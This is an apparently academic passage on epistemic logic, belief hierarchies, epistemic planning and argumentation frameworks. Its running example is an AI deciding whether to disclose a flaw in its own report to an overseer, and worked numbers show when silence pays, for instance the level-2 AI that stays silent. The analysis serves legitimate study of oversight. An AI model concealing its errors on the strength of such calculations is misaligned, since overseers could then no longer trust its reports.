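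Yemini and Cohen had earlier proved the impossibility by induction on the number of messages. Suppose some protocol leads to an attack after n deliveries. The sender of the last message would attack even if that message were lost, since the sender can't tell whether it arrived. The other general must then attack without it too, so n − 1 deliveries are enough. Repeating the argument leads to an attack with no messages delivered.

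The theorem is about protocols that *never* let one general attack alone. If the generals accept a small risk of that, A can send ten messengers and attack, and B can attack if at least one arrives. Some decisions also don't depend on common knowledge. The AI deciding whether to disclose needed a belief of depth three, and a few acknowledgements can establish statements of that depth. In a debate with a shared transcript, a statement becomes common knowledge if nobody doubts that everyone is reading the same transcript.

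### Planning what others will know

So far the task was to work out the effects of given events. *Epistemic planning* instead starts with a model, a goal and a finite set of available actions, each of which is an event model. The planner searches for a sequence of actions after which the goal is true. The goal may be about nested knowledge.

For example, an overseer might want to know b without the AI knowing that she knows. Suppose we start with two possible worlds, "flawed" and "sound", and "flawed" is the actual one. Three actions are possible: the AI discloses b, the overseer reads the log while the AI watches, or she reads it unobserved. Reading it unobserved achieves the goal in one step. The other two actions make b common knowledge, and after that no further messages can achieve the goal, because they can't restore a possibility that everyone has ruled out.

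This example is easy, but Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that epistemic planning with unrestricted event models is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every planning task whether a plan exists. Researchers have since looked for restrictions that make the problem decidable. These include limits on the nesting depth of preconditions and limits on *postconditions*, which describe how an event changes the facts, as when the AI repairs the flaw.

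| Preconditions | Changes to facts | Does a plan exist? |
|---|---|---|
| about facts only | none | decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| about facts only | yes, depending on facts only | decidable, but can be very slow for deeply nested goals |
| nesting depth at most 1 | none | undecidable |
| nesting depth at most 1 | yes, depending on facts only | undecidable |

The problem in the third row was open until *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settled it. Earlier work had proved undecidability without changes to facts only by allowing preconditions of depth two.

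The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Each instance of the problem has several kinds of domino, each with one string of 0s and 1s on its top half and another on its bottom half. The task is to determine whether some row of these dominoes, repeats allowed, spells the same string along the top as along the bottom. Achilleos encodes the row's top and bottom strings as two chains of possible worlds. Some actions add a domino to the row by lengthening the chains. Another action ends this stage, and the remaining actions remove matching symbols from the ends of the chains. The goal is true only if both chains can shrink to nothing, so a program that could always tell whether a plan exists would also solve Post's problem. The proof covers two or more agents, even if they satisfy S5.

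The log belongs in the top row because its preconditions are only about whether there is a flaw. But a sincere statement of b has the precondition "the speaker knows b", which has depth one. A planner that has to handle both sincere statements and hidden observations therefore works in a class of problems for which no general algorithm exists, although not every problem in the class is hard.

Achilleos suggests that the depth of the preconditions may be the wrong measure of difficulty, since other restrictions do restore decidability. One limits the length of the plan. Another requires that no two events in an action can occur at the same world, so each world has at most one successor and the model never grows. This rules out the log example, because the AI's uncertainty there consists in two events being possible at the same world. With a single agent, the result depends on axiom 5, by which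 an agent knows what it doesn't know. The problem is NP-complete if the agent satisfies this axiom but can be undecidable otherwise, even though there is no other agent to reason about.

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) limits the planner instead of the actions. The planner ignores differences between situations that show up only in statements deeper than a chosen bound. After each action, it replaces its model with the smallest one that agrees on every statement up to that bound. An action with preconditions of depth c can use up c levels of the bound, because the planner has to evaluate those preconditions in a simplified model. A bound of cu + o is enough to find any plan of at most u actions for a goal of depth o. For example, a bound of 5 × 1 + 3 = 8 is enough for five sincere statements, each with a precondition of depth one, and a goal of depth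 three.

Any plan the program finds is correct, and if a plan exists, the program will eventually find it as it raises the bound. If there is no plan, it may search forever. Even with a fixed bound, the number of situations to tell apart grows extremely fast with depth. With p facts and a agents, the number at depth h is at most 2^(p + a × the number at depth h − 1). For one fact and two agents, this gives 2 situations at depth zero, 32 at depth one and 2⁶⁵ (about 3.7 × 10¹⁹) at depth two. These are worst-case numbers, and a real search may visit very few of the situations.

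In tests, the program consistently beat a standard planner. In one task, an agent had to turn on a row of switches, each watched by a different supervisor. With eight switches, the program took 16 seconds and the standard planner took five minutes. With nine, the program took three minutes, while the standard planner had not finished after thirty minutes. But this task was designed to show the method's strengths, and its goal was only that the switches be on, so the program could ignore what anyone knew about anyone else.

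A debater must also plan for an opponent who chooses half of the messages. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019) extends epistemic planning to this adversarial case. If the conditions for taking an action concern only facts, the problem becomes a turn-based game on a finite graph, which existing algorithms can solve. Once the conditions can also concern what somebody knows, the problem is undecidable, because it includes epistemic planning without an opponent, which is already undecidable.

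## Belief hierarchies with probabilities

Whether the AI should disclose the flaw in its report depended on the probability p that the overseer had found the flaw and the probability q that an overseer who had found it also knew that the AI knew about it. Possible-worlds models don't include probabilities, so game theorists assign them to the worlds an agent considers possible. Because each world specifies what the other agent believes, this also assigns probabilities to those beliefs.

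A *first-order belief* is a probability for a plain fact, such as 0.5 that the report has a flaw. A *second-order belief* is a probability distribution over the facts and the other agent's first-order beliefs. A third-order belief also covers the other agent's second-order beliefs, and so on without end. Siniscalchi (2007) stresses in *Epistemic Game Theory* that a second-order belief has to cover facts and beliefs jointly. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the report is flawed. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is certain it is flawed and a 50% chance that the AI is certain it isn't. She could assign these separate probabilities whether she thought the AI was always right or always wrong.

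### Types

In 1967, the game theorist John Harsanyi found a way to specify an infinite belief hierarchy without writing it out, which would be impossible. His method gives each agent a list of *types*. A type is a label for everything private to the agent, and the modeller assigns each type one probability distribution over the facts and the other agent's types. These distributions determine all the higher-order beliefs.

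In the flawed report example, the AI has two possible types, one that noticed the flaw and one that noticed nothing. The overseer also has two, one who found the flaw and one who found nothing. Neither sees a flaw that isn't there. The whole model fits in four rows, with invented numbers.

| Type | Flawed, and the other agent has seen it | Flawed, and the other agent has missed it | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
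| AI that noticed the flaw | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AI that noticed nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Overseer who found the flaw | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Overseer who found nothing | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The AI that noticed the flaw has the first-order belief that the report is certainly flawed. Its second-order belief comes from looking up what each type of overseer thinks about the report. The AI gives probability 0.6 to an overseer who is certain of the flaw, and 0.4 to one who gives the flaw probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. At the third order, it gives probability 0.6 to an overseer who thinks it 75% likely that the AI is certain of the flaw, and 0.4 to one who thinks this only one-third likely. Each higher-order belief can be worked out from the same four rows.

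The table also improves on q, under which an overseer either knew or did not know that the AI had noticed the flaw. Let r be the probability, according to an overseer who found the flaw, that the AI noticed it too, and suppose that a silent AI gets 0.5 × (1 − r) from her. Silence is then worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × (1 − r), or 0.7 − 0.3r. At r = 0.75 this is 0.475, less than the 0.6 for disclosure. Silence is better for the AI only if r is below 1/3. This calculation takes r from the table, so it assumes that the overseer infers nothing from the silence itself.

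### A space that contains every type

A table with four rows leaves out most of the beliefs that an AI or an overseer could have. Could any list of types include them all?

A second-order belief implies a probability for the flaw, which must match the first-order belief. Siniscalchi calls hierarchies that pass this test at every order *coherent*; the rest make no sense and can be set aside. Types always generate coherent hierarchies. An agent of any type is also certain that the other agent's hierarchy is coherent, that the other agent is certain of this, and so on.

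Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that a *universal type space* exists, which contains all hierarchies of this kind. If S is the set of possible facts and T the set of types, then with two agents

T = the set of all probability distributions on S × T.

So the types are exactly the distributions over the facts and the other agent's types. Any smaller type space fits inside the universal one once the modeller removes duplicate types. The proof requires S to be compact, which every finite set is. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, later proved without topological assumptions that a universal type space exists.

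Harsanyi's method therefore doesn't exclude any reasonable belief, though a particular table does exclude some. By contrast, Siniscalchi reports another result of Heifetz and Samet, that there is no universal model for possible-worlds models built from cells of indistinguishable worlds.

Mertens and Zamir also showed that finite type spaces can approximate any part of the universal space as closely as we like. But two hierarchies can be close in this sense and still lead to different behaviour, as the electronic mail game below shows, so this result doesn't justify ignoring very high orders of belief.

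### The common prior

All four rows of the table come from one distribution:

| Situation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Flawed, both saw it | 0.3 |
| Flawed, only the AI saw it | 0.2 |
| Flawed, only the overseer saw it | 0.1 |
| Flawed, both missed it | 0.1 |
| Sound | 0.3 |

For example, the AI that noticed the flaw knows it is in one of the first two situations, which have a total probability of 0.5. It therefore assigns probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 to the one whose original probability was 0.3. A *common prior* is a probability distribution from which every agent's beliefs can be derived by updating on that agent's private information.

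Most type spaces don't have a common prior, but the one in the example does. The AI that noticed the flaw considers "both saw it" 1.5 times as likely as "only the AI saw it". The overseer who found nothing considers "only the AI saw it" twice as likely as "both missed it". The AI that noticed nothing considers "both missed it" and "only the overseer saw it" equally likely. The overseer who found the flaw considers "only the overseer saw it" a third as likely as "both saw it". These comparisons form a cycle, so the ratios can come from one distribution only if their product is 1, and 1.5 × 2 × 1 × 1/3 = 1. If the AI that noticed the flaw instead gave the overseer a 0.1 chance of having found it, the product would be 2/27, and no common prior would fit.

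Aumann (1976) showed in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and the probabilities they now give to some event are common knowledge, then these probabilities are equal.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the AI gives the flaw probability x and the overseer gives it y. The set of all worlds reachable from the actual one through either agent's relation divides into the AI's cells, and the AI's probability is x in each of them. The prior probability of the flaw within the whole set is an average over these cells, so it is also x. The set also divides into the overseer's cells, so by the same reasoning this probability is y, and therefore x = y.

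Suppose that neither the AI nor the overseer has noticed a flaw. The AI then assigns a flaw probability 0.4, and the overseer assigns it 0.5. Each sincerely states its number. Either would have said 1 if it had noticed a flaw, so each learns that the other noticed nothing. The only remaining possibilities are "both missed it" (prior probability 0.1) and "sound" (0.3), so both agents lower their probability of a flaw to 0.25.

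People disagree openly all the time. An Econlib post on Cowen and Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?* notes that the theorem needs many strong assumptions. The one most open to doubt here is the common prior, which requires that the two agents would believe the same thing if they had the same information. If reviewers rarely caught flaws during an AI's training, the AI may expect its overseer to miss them too, while an overseer with a different education and career expects to catch most of them.

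I see no reason why an AI and its overseer should have the same prior probability distribution, even if training data and education count as information, as a defender of common priors can argue. The prior would then be what is left without that information, which is an architecture with random weights for the AI and whatever a newborn has for the overseer.

If an AI and an overseer don't share a common prior, they may still disagree after telling each other everything, even if both are honest and reason well. Foxabbott and colleagues don't assume a common prior in their evaluation games. Without that assumption, a modeller has to specify each agent's beliefs separately and can no longer use the agreement theorem.

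### Agents that stop after a few levels

Harsanyi's types have beliefs at every order, which is a demanding assumption. In *level-k* models, a level-0 agent follows a simple rule, and a level-k agent chooses its best action assuming that the other agent reasons at a lower level, which in the simplest version is level k − 1. Suppose a level-0 AI reports every flaw it notices. We can then work out how agents at higher levels behave, now allowing the overseer to draw conclusions from the AI's silence.

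| Level | Agent | Expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI | none | reports every flaw it notices |
| 1 | Overseer | the AI reports what it notices | takes silence to mean that the AI missed the flaw, so r = 0 |
| 2 | AI | r = 0 | stays silent, which is worth 0.7 |
| 3 | Overseer | the AI never reports a flaw | learns nothing from silence, so r = 0.75 |
| 4 | AI | r = 0.75 | discloses, since silence is worth only 0.475 |

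A level-5 overseer expects disclosure again and reasons like the one at level 1, so the pattern repeats forever. In equilibrium, by contrast, an AI that noticed the flaw stays silent one time in six. An overseer who found the flaw and hears nothing then calculates r = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.1) = 1/3. At that value, silence and disclosure are both worth 0.6, so the AI has no reason to change. Level-k agents never reach this equilibrium. A level-k model's prediction about disclosure depends on the level we assign to the AI and on a guess about what a level-0 AI does.

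*Cognitive hierarchy* models relax this assumption by letting an agent believe that others are spread over all the lower levels. *Opponent-Model Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2024) describes the version by Camerer, Ho and Chong, who used a Poisson distribution over those levels and tested their model against data on human behaviour. In our example, an AI that is unsure whether its overseer has r = 0 or r = 0.75 stays silent if it assigns the trusting one a probability above 5/9.

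More levels can also change what an agent is trying to do. The forum post *My take on higher-order game theory* uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who predicts that the other will go straight swerves. A driver who knows that the other is predicting their move can therefore commit to going straight, and the other will swerve. At higher levels, according to the post, the game becomes a race to commit first.

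Level-k models also assume that an agent who stops at level k can't think about anything deeper, which is too strong. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Kets, 2012) notes that it is very hard to track whether John Dean knew that Nixon knew that Dean knew that Nixon knew about the Watergate burglary, but that two people who make eye contact across a table easily grasp that their eye contact is common knowledge.

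Kets's solution is to let a type lump together several of the other agent's types. An agent has depth k if it has beliefs about every event of order k but not about some events of higher order. Suppose two types of overseer found the flaw, but only one of them suspects the AI. An AI that doesn't distinguish them can have a value for p but not for r.

Such an agent can still have a belief about a higher-order event if that event is equivalent to one of low enough order. Eye contact is an example, because whenever two people have it, both believe that they do, and every higher level of belief follows from that. Public announcements work the same way. So an AI and an overseer who both reason only a few levels deep can have common belief about what a shared transcript contains, but they may be unable to form any belief about what each thinks the other has concluded from it.

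### Planning around another planner

The models so far describe a single choice, but an AI and its overseer may interact over many rounds. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends a standard model of planning under uncertainty, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), to this case. In a POMDP, an agent acts in a world whose state it can't see directly, receives noisy observations, and updates a probability distribution over the states.

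Their example is the tiger game. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the right door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which lets the agent hear a growl that indicates the tiger's side with 85% accuracy. An agent that has one choice left should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure the tiger is behind the other one. One growl isn't enough, but two from the same side make the agent about 97% sure.

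In the two-agent version, a second agent faces the same doors. If either agent opens one, the tiger moves to a random side, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. A door creaks when the other agent opens it, but a listener identifies the sound correctly only 90% of the time. To decide how far to trust the growls it has heard, an agent has to estimate whether the other opened a door, which depends on what the other has heard.

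An *interactive POMDP* therefore includes models of the other agent in the state. After each round, an agent updates its beliefs as follows:

1. For each model it considers possible, it works out what the other agent would have done, given the beliefs in that model.
2. It predicts how both agents' actions changed the world.
3. For each observation the other agent might have received, it updates the other's beliefs as the other would.
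4. It weights all these combinations by how well they explain its own observation, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

The first and third steps require the agent to solve the other's planning problem, which may include a model of the agent itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this regress with a level 0, where an agent treats the other as random noise in the environment. A level-0 agent's problem is an ordinary POMDP, and solving it gives probabilities for that agent's actions. A level-1 agent can insert these probabilities into its own problem, which then also becomes an ordinary POMDP. The procedure continues up to the chosen level.

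If an agent considers M models at each level, planning at level l requires it to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. Solving even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard for a fixed number of rounds and undecidable if there is no limit. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) identifies three difficulties: the space of beliefs is enormous, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and nesting makes both problems worse. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) eases the problem of the large belief space by following a random sample of beliefs at each level, but this does not reduce the number of plans.

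An agent that models the other agent plans at least as well as one that treats the other as noise, and usually better. It can still fail against an opponent who reasons more deeply than it does. The framework also assumes that no agent can directly observe or change another's model. This is reasonable for two debaters, but an overseer who inspects an AI's internal states or retrains it violates the assumption.

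### The electronic mail game

High orders of belief are worth modelling only if they affect what agents should do. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) constructed a case where they do, however high the order. The game resembles the coordinated attack problem, except that the players accept risks and maximise their expected payoff.

In a simplified version, two players, Ann and Bob, can each act or hold back. A player who holds back gets 0. If an opportunity exists and both act, each gets 2. A player who acts alone, or when there is no opportunity, loses 4. The opportunity exists with probability 0.49, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Only Ann learns whether it exists. If it does, her computer automatically emails Bob's, his confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email gets lost. Each email gets lost with probability 0.01.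 Ann and Bob each see how many emails their own computer has sent.

Suppose Ann's computer has sent 100. Both players know about the opportunity, both know that both know, and so on for many levels. If it were common knowledge, they could both act and get 2 each. Yet they hold back, for the following reasons:

- If Ann's computer has sent nothing, there is no opportunity, and she holds back.
- If Bob's has sent nothing, there was almost certainly no opportunity. The alternative, that Ann's first email got lost, has a probability of about 1%. Bob holds back.
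- If Ann's has sent one email, either that email got lost or Bob's confirmation did. The chance that hers did is 0.01, against 0.99 × 0.01 for his, so hers is slightly the likelier, at 50.25%. In that case Bob has sent nothing and holds back. Acting is therefore worth at most 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 4, or about −1, and Ann holds back.
- If Bob's has sent one, it is again slightly more likely that his email got lost than that Ann's reply did. In that case Ann has sent only one and holds back, so Bob does too.

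The same argument applies at two emails, at three, and at every higher number, but it depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for acting together were 5 instead of 2, acting after one email could be worth about 0.5, and the third step would fail.

It also depends on the confirmations. Suppose the computers send only Ann's first email. Ann can then act whenever there is an opportunity, and Bob can act whenever he gets the email. Ann expects 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94, and neither player gains by doing anything else. They coordinate almost every time, with far fewer levels of mutual knowledge. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players symmetrically, and they can also coordinate if messages rarely fail. So counting levels of knowledge is a poor way to predict whether two agents will act together. Each player's expectation of what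 the other will do when a message goes missing matters more.

A common reply is that people don't reason that deeply. To conclude that she should hold back after 100 emails, Ann needs about 200 steps of reasoning about what she and Bob would do. Suppose instead that level-0 players act whenever they know about the opportunity. At level 1, Ann acts once her computer has sent two emails, and Bob acts once his has sent one. Every two further levels raise each player's threshold by one email, and at level 4 both thresholds are three. When there is an opportunity, both computers send at least three emails about 95% of the time.

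I find this a convincing explanation of why people would do better than the theory predicts. It is less reassuring about AI systems, because a system that could follow the argument to the end would do worse here than one that stopped early, unless it also expected the other player to stop early.

### Beliefs that no model can include

Even an agent with unlimited time would face a limit of another kind. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006), start from a sentence about two players, which we can restate for the AI and the overseer:

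The AI believes that the overseer assumes that the AI believes that the overseer's assumption is wrong.

An agent's *assumption* is its strongest belief, the one from which all its other beliefs follow. An AI cannot believe that its overseer's assumption is "The AI believes that my assumption is wrong." If the AI does believe that the overseer's assumption is wrong, then the assumption is right in the AI's view, so the AI doesn't believe that it is wrong. If the AI doesn't believe that the assumption is wrong, then the assumption is wrong in the AI's view, so the AI does believe that it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

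The theorem concerns models in which each agent has a set of states and, in each state, considers some of the other agent's states possible. Suppose the agents can think about anything that first-order logic can express about the model, using words such as "not", "and" and "every". Then every such model leaves out some belief that its own language can express, because there is a statement about one agent that is true in some state but that the other agent doesn't assume in any state.

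If agents can think about every set of states, counting shows that any finite model must leave out some possible assumption. If the overseer has two states, there are three non-empty sets of them, so the AI needs at least three states to assume each one. Three AI states form seven non-empty sets, so the overseer needs at least seven states, and so on. Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem is stronger because it also covers infinite models and considers only the sets that the language can describe.

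This doesn't contradict Mertens and Zamir. Their universal space contains every coherent hierarchy of probabilities, but it doesn't need to contain a type that assumes each statement of such a rich language. Brandenburger and Keisler construct complete models for a language that has "and", "or", "every", "believes" and "assumes" but lacks "not". Every model for the full language, however, has a gap (a missing belief) at one of six fairly simple statements, one of which is that Bob considers everything possible.

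## Uncertainty inside an argumentation framework

An AI doesn't need a belief hierarchy if it is uncertain only about which arguments its overseer has. In the flawed report example, the arguments were a (the conclusion stands), b (there is a flaw) and c (the conclusion doesn't depend on the flawed step). Several formalisms represent this single-level uncertainty by marking parts of Dung's graphs as uncertain.

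### Completions

In an *incomplete argumentation framework*, each argument and each attack is either certain or uncertain. A *completion* is an ordinary framework made by deciding whether to include each uncertain element. It contains all the certain arguments and any selection of the uncertain ones. Between the arguments it contains, it has all the certain attacks and any selection of the uncertain ones. A framework with n uncertain elements has at most 2ⁿ completions. Mailly (2020) notes in *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* that there may be fewer, because an attack can't appear without both of its arguments.

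Suppose the overseer has all three arguments, but the AI doesn't know whether she will treat c as an answer to b. She may agree that the conclusion doesn't depend on the flawed step and still think a report with such a flaw should be rejected. The attack from c to b is then the only uncertain part of the framework, so there are two completions, one with the attack and one without it.

| Attacks in the completion | Grounded extension | Does the conclusion stand? |
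|---|---|---|
| c attacks b, b attacks a | {a, c} | yes |
| b attacks a | {b, c} | no |

An argument is *possibly accepted* if at least one completion accepts it and *necessarily accepted* if all of them do. So a and b are each possibly but not necessarily accepted, while c is necessarily accepted. The stable rule gives the same results because the grounded extension is the only stable extension in both completions. If the AI is also unsure whether the overseer has c, there are two uncertain elements but only three completions. In the third, c is missing and b defeats a.

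Some completions have several extensions, so a question about acceptance must also specify whether the argument has to be in some extension or in every one. Dorothea Baumeister and her co-authors worked out how hard the four resulting questions are, and Mailly tabulates their results. The table below also covers the *preferred* rule, whose extensions are the largest conflict-free sets that defend all their members.

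| Is the argument in … | Grounded | Stable | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| some extension of some completion? | NP | NP | NP |
| some extension of every completion? | coNP | Π₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ |
| every extension of some completion? | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₃ᵖ |
| every extension of every completion? | coNP | coNP | Π₂ᵖ |

Each problem is complete for the class shown, meaning it is among the hardest in that class. An NP problem is to decide whether something exists that a program can check quickly, and a coNP problem is to decide whether everything of some sort passes a quick check. Problems in the classes with subscripts alternate between "there is" and "for every", and the subscript is the number of alternating blocks. "Some extension of some completion" needs one block, because an algorithm can guess the completion and the extension together, while "some extension of every completion" needs two. The preferred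 rule can add another block, because showing that a set is as large as possible means ruling out every larger one.

Without uncertainty, a program can compute the grounded extension quickly, so the difficulty in that column comes entirely from the number of completions, which can exceed a million with only twenty uncertain elements. All the classes in the table still lie within PSPACE, and satisfiability in the logic of knowledge is PSPACE-complete for two or more agents.

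One early definition of when a set of arguments could be an extension was flawed because it first removed from the set any arguments missing from the completion. Suppose b is uncertain and attacks a. The set {a, b} then passes the test, because in the completion without b only {a} is left, and {a} is an extension. But nobody could reasonably accept a and b together. A later definition requires the whole set to be an extension of the completion. This also makes the problem easier under the stable rule, where it goes from NP-complete to solvable in polynomial time.

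### Uncertain directions, dependencies and control

Sometimes we know that two arguments conflict but not which one attacks the other. The overseer may think that c answers b, that b discredits c, or that each counts against the other. A *rich incomplete argumentation framework* adds this kind of uncertainty by allowing all three completions for each such conflict. In our example, the grounded extension is {a, c} if only c attacks b, and {b} if only b attacks c. If they attack each other, the grounded extension is empty, and {a, c} and {b} are both stable extensions.

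Mailly proves that ordinary incomplete frameworks can't represent this. If we mark both attacks as uncertain, we get a fourth completion with no conflict. If we make either attack certain, it appears in every completion, which is also wrong. Yet the complexity results above don't change, because guessing a completion is no harder for a rich framework than for an ordinary one.

A more general solution is to add *dependencies*, which are conditions that every completion must meet. Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro introduced them in 2021. There are three basic forms, where X and Y are sets of uncertain elements:

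- if all of X is present, at least one member of Y is too,
- at least one member of X is present,
- the members of X are not all present together.

Suppose the AI is unsure whether the overseer has b and whether she has c. In one of the four completions she has c but not b, which makes little sense if she could only have learned that the flawed step doesn't matter by learning about the flaw. The dependency "if c is present, so is b" removes this completion and leaves three, in which she has only a, a and b, or all three arguments. Similarly, a dependency requiring at least one of two opposite attacks can represent the uncertain attack direction found in rich frameworks.

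Dependencies can pick out any set of completions. To exclude one completion, let X be the uncertain elements it contains and Y those it lacks, and require that if all of X is present, at least one member of Y is too. Only that completion violates this condition. If X is empty, the condition is simply that at least one member of Y is present, and if Y is empty, it is that not all of X is present. Adding such a condition for every unwanted completion leaves exactly the ones we want.

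Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis introduced *control argumentation frameworks* in 2018. These have a certain part, an uncertain part for what the agent doesn't know, and control arguments that the agent can choose to present. The agent looks for a set of control arguments that gets its target accepted in every completion. Suppose the AI's target is a, its control argument is c, and it doesn't know whether the overseer has b. If it says nothing, a is only possibly accepted. If it presents c, and c certainly attacks b, then a is accepted whether or not she has b. If the attack from c to b is also uncertain, presenting c doesn't guarantee that a is accepted, because she may have b and not regard c as an answer to it.

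### Two meanings of a probability

Completions show what could be the case but not how likely it is. Two common ways of adding probabilities to an argumentation framework give the numbers different meanings.

One method is to put a probability on each graph, which specialists call the constellations approach. If the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the overseer will treat c as an answer to b, the graph with that attack gets 0.7 and the graph without it gets 0.3. Given the AI's uncertainty about the overseer, the probability of acceptance is then 0.7 for a, 0.3 for b and 1 for c.

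If several elements are uncertain, their separate probabilities aren't enough to calculate how likely the conclusion is to stand. Suppose the AI gives probability 0.4 to an overseer with only a, 0.4 to one with a and b, and 0.2 to one with all three, and it is certain that c answers b. The conclusion stands with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The probability that b is present is 0.6, and the probability that c is present is 0.2. If we wrongly treat these as independent, b is present without c with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the conclusion stands with probability 0.52. The error comes from giving weight to an overseer who has c but not b.

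The other way is to leave the graph fixed and give each argument a degree of belief. In *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences*, these degrees come from a probability distribution over sets of arguments. The degree of belief in an argument is the total probability of the sets that contain it. An agent believes the argument if this is above 0.5 and disbelieves it if it is below 0.5. For example, an overseer might have this distribution:

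| Set of arguments | Probability |
|---|---|
| {a, c} | 0.6 |
| {b, c} | 0.1 |
| {b} | 0.2 |
| none | 0.1 |

The overseer's degree of belief is 0.6 in a, 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 in b, and 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 in c, so she believes a and c and disbelieves b. These numbers measure how strongly she believes each argument, and the AI may know them exactly. The two approaches can therefore give very different results for the same chain. If everyone is certain that c attacks b and b attacks a, the first approach assigns probability 1 to a, but the overseer may find c unconvincing and believe a only to degree 0.3.

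### Epistemic graphs

So far, the overseer's degrees of belief don't have to fit the graph. She could give positive probability to {a, b}, even though b attacks a. *Epistemic graphs* let the modeller decide how far one belief should constrain another. Their arrows can stand for attack, support, or an influence that is neither. The modeller writes the constraints as inequalities between probabilities, joined by words such as "and", "not" and "if". For the flawed report, one constraint might be "if p(b) > 0.5, then p(a) < 0.5", where p is the overseer's degree of belief. If p(b) is 0.4, this constraint doesn't restrict p(a), so the AI can leave open whatever it doesn't know about her.

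The main intended use is for an agent in a debate to model another participant's beliefs and choose its next move accordingly. People can read the same arguments differently, partly because everyday arguments leave premises or conclusions unstated. *Epistemic Graphs* gives the example of two passengers who wonder whether their train will be on time. A travel app predicts that it will. Jack has found the app unreliable, so its prediction has no effect on his belief. Jill trusts it, and believes that the train will be on time as long as she believes the app more than a fellow passenger who says that the train usually runs late. Her constraint could be written as

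if p(app) − p(passenger) > 0, then p(on time) > 0.5.

Under Dung's rules, two people with the same argument graph must reach the same result. This is a poor assumption to make about an overseer, and Jack's model would leave this constraint out.

In another example, a program tries to persuade a woman called Rachel to stop smoking. It recommends yoga classes, which earlier users had liked. Rachel strongly disagrees and ends the conversation. She uses a wheelchair and the classes don't suit her, but the program's graph doesn't include this argument. An epistemic graph can at least record that she disbelieves an argument even though nothing in the graph attacks it, whereas Dung's rules would always accept such an argument. But it doesn't show why she disbelieves it or what the program should recommend instead.

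### Arguments that appear and disappear together

The arguments in these graphs have no inner structure, but a real opponent builds her arguments from the facts she knows and the inferences she can draw. If she doesn't know a fact, she can't make any argument that uses it. This raises the question of whether an incomplete framework still gives the right set of alternatives.

Suppose a log contains the evidence for both b and c. An overseer who has read it has all three arguments, and one who hasn't has only a. Argument a is accepted in both cases, so it is necessarily accepted. If the AI simply marks b and c as uncertain, it also gets a completion with b but not c, where a is rejected, even though no overseer could have b without c.

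Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2026) study this problem in *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*. They mainly use ASPIC+, a system that builds arguments from premises and inference rules. The premises and rules can be uncertain, and each way of resolving this uncertainty produces a Dung graph, called a completion. One formalism is *at least as expressive* as another if every framework in the second has a counterpart in the first with the same set of completions. Arguments may be renamed, but the renaming must be the same across all completions.

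This last condition matters because two pairs of graphs can look alike when compared graph by graph but differ in where an argument is accepted. In one pair, b attacks a in the first graph, and the second contains only a. In another pair, the first graph is the same, but the second contains only b. Both pairs consist of one graph with a single attack and one with an isolated argument. But a is accepted in the second graph of the first pair and in neither graph of the other pair. The definition doesn't depend on any particular acceptance rule.

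By this measure, Proietti and Yuste-Ginel find a strict order, from least to most expressive:

1. frameworks with uncertain arguments and no dependencies,
2. ASPIC+ with uncertain premises,
3. ASPIC+ with uncertain rules,
4. frameworks with uncertain arguments and dependencies of the form "if all of X is present, so is y",
5. frameworks with uncertain arguments and all the dependencies above.

The log example shows that uncertain premises can express cases that plain uncertain arguments can't. Uncertain rules can express still more. Suppose the opponent may or may not be able to infer b. If she can, she may also be able to infer a from b, or c from b, or both. The possible sets of arguments are then the empty set, {b}, {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. Uncertain premises can't produce exactly these sets, because argument a would need a premise that b and c don't use, and ASPIC+ counts every premise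 as an argument, so there would be a fourth argument.

A strict rule is one whose conclusion always follows from its premises. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel explain that such a rule can still be uncertain when the framework describes what an agent thinks of its opponent, because the agent doesn't know whether the opponent will apply it. Uncertain strict rules can therefore represent a judge who has all the facts but may not draw the conclusions that follow from them, which the standard logic of knowledge can't do.

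The step from premises to rules assumes that any argument can be preferred to any other, which is unusual because ASPIC+ normally derives these preferences from the strength of the premises and rules. The construction fails for the two most popular ways of deriving them, but it works if all arguments are equally strong. Some comparisons also remain open for assumption-based argumentation, a related system. For example, nobody has shown whether its versions with uncertain rules or assumptions can reproduce every framework with plain uncertain arguments.

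### Uncertain preferences

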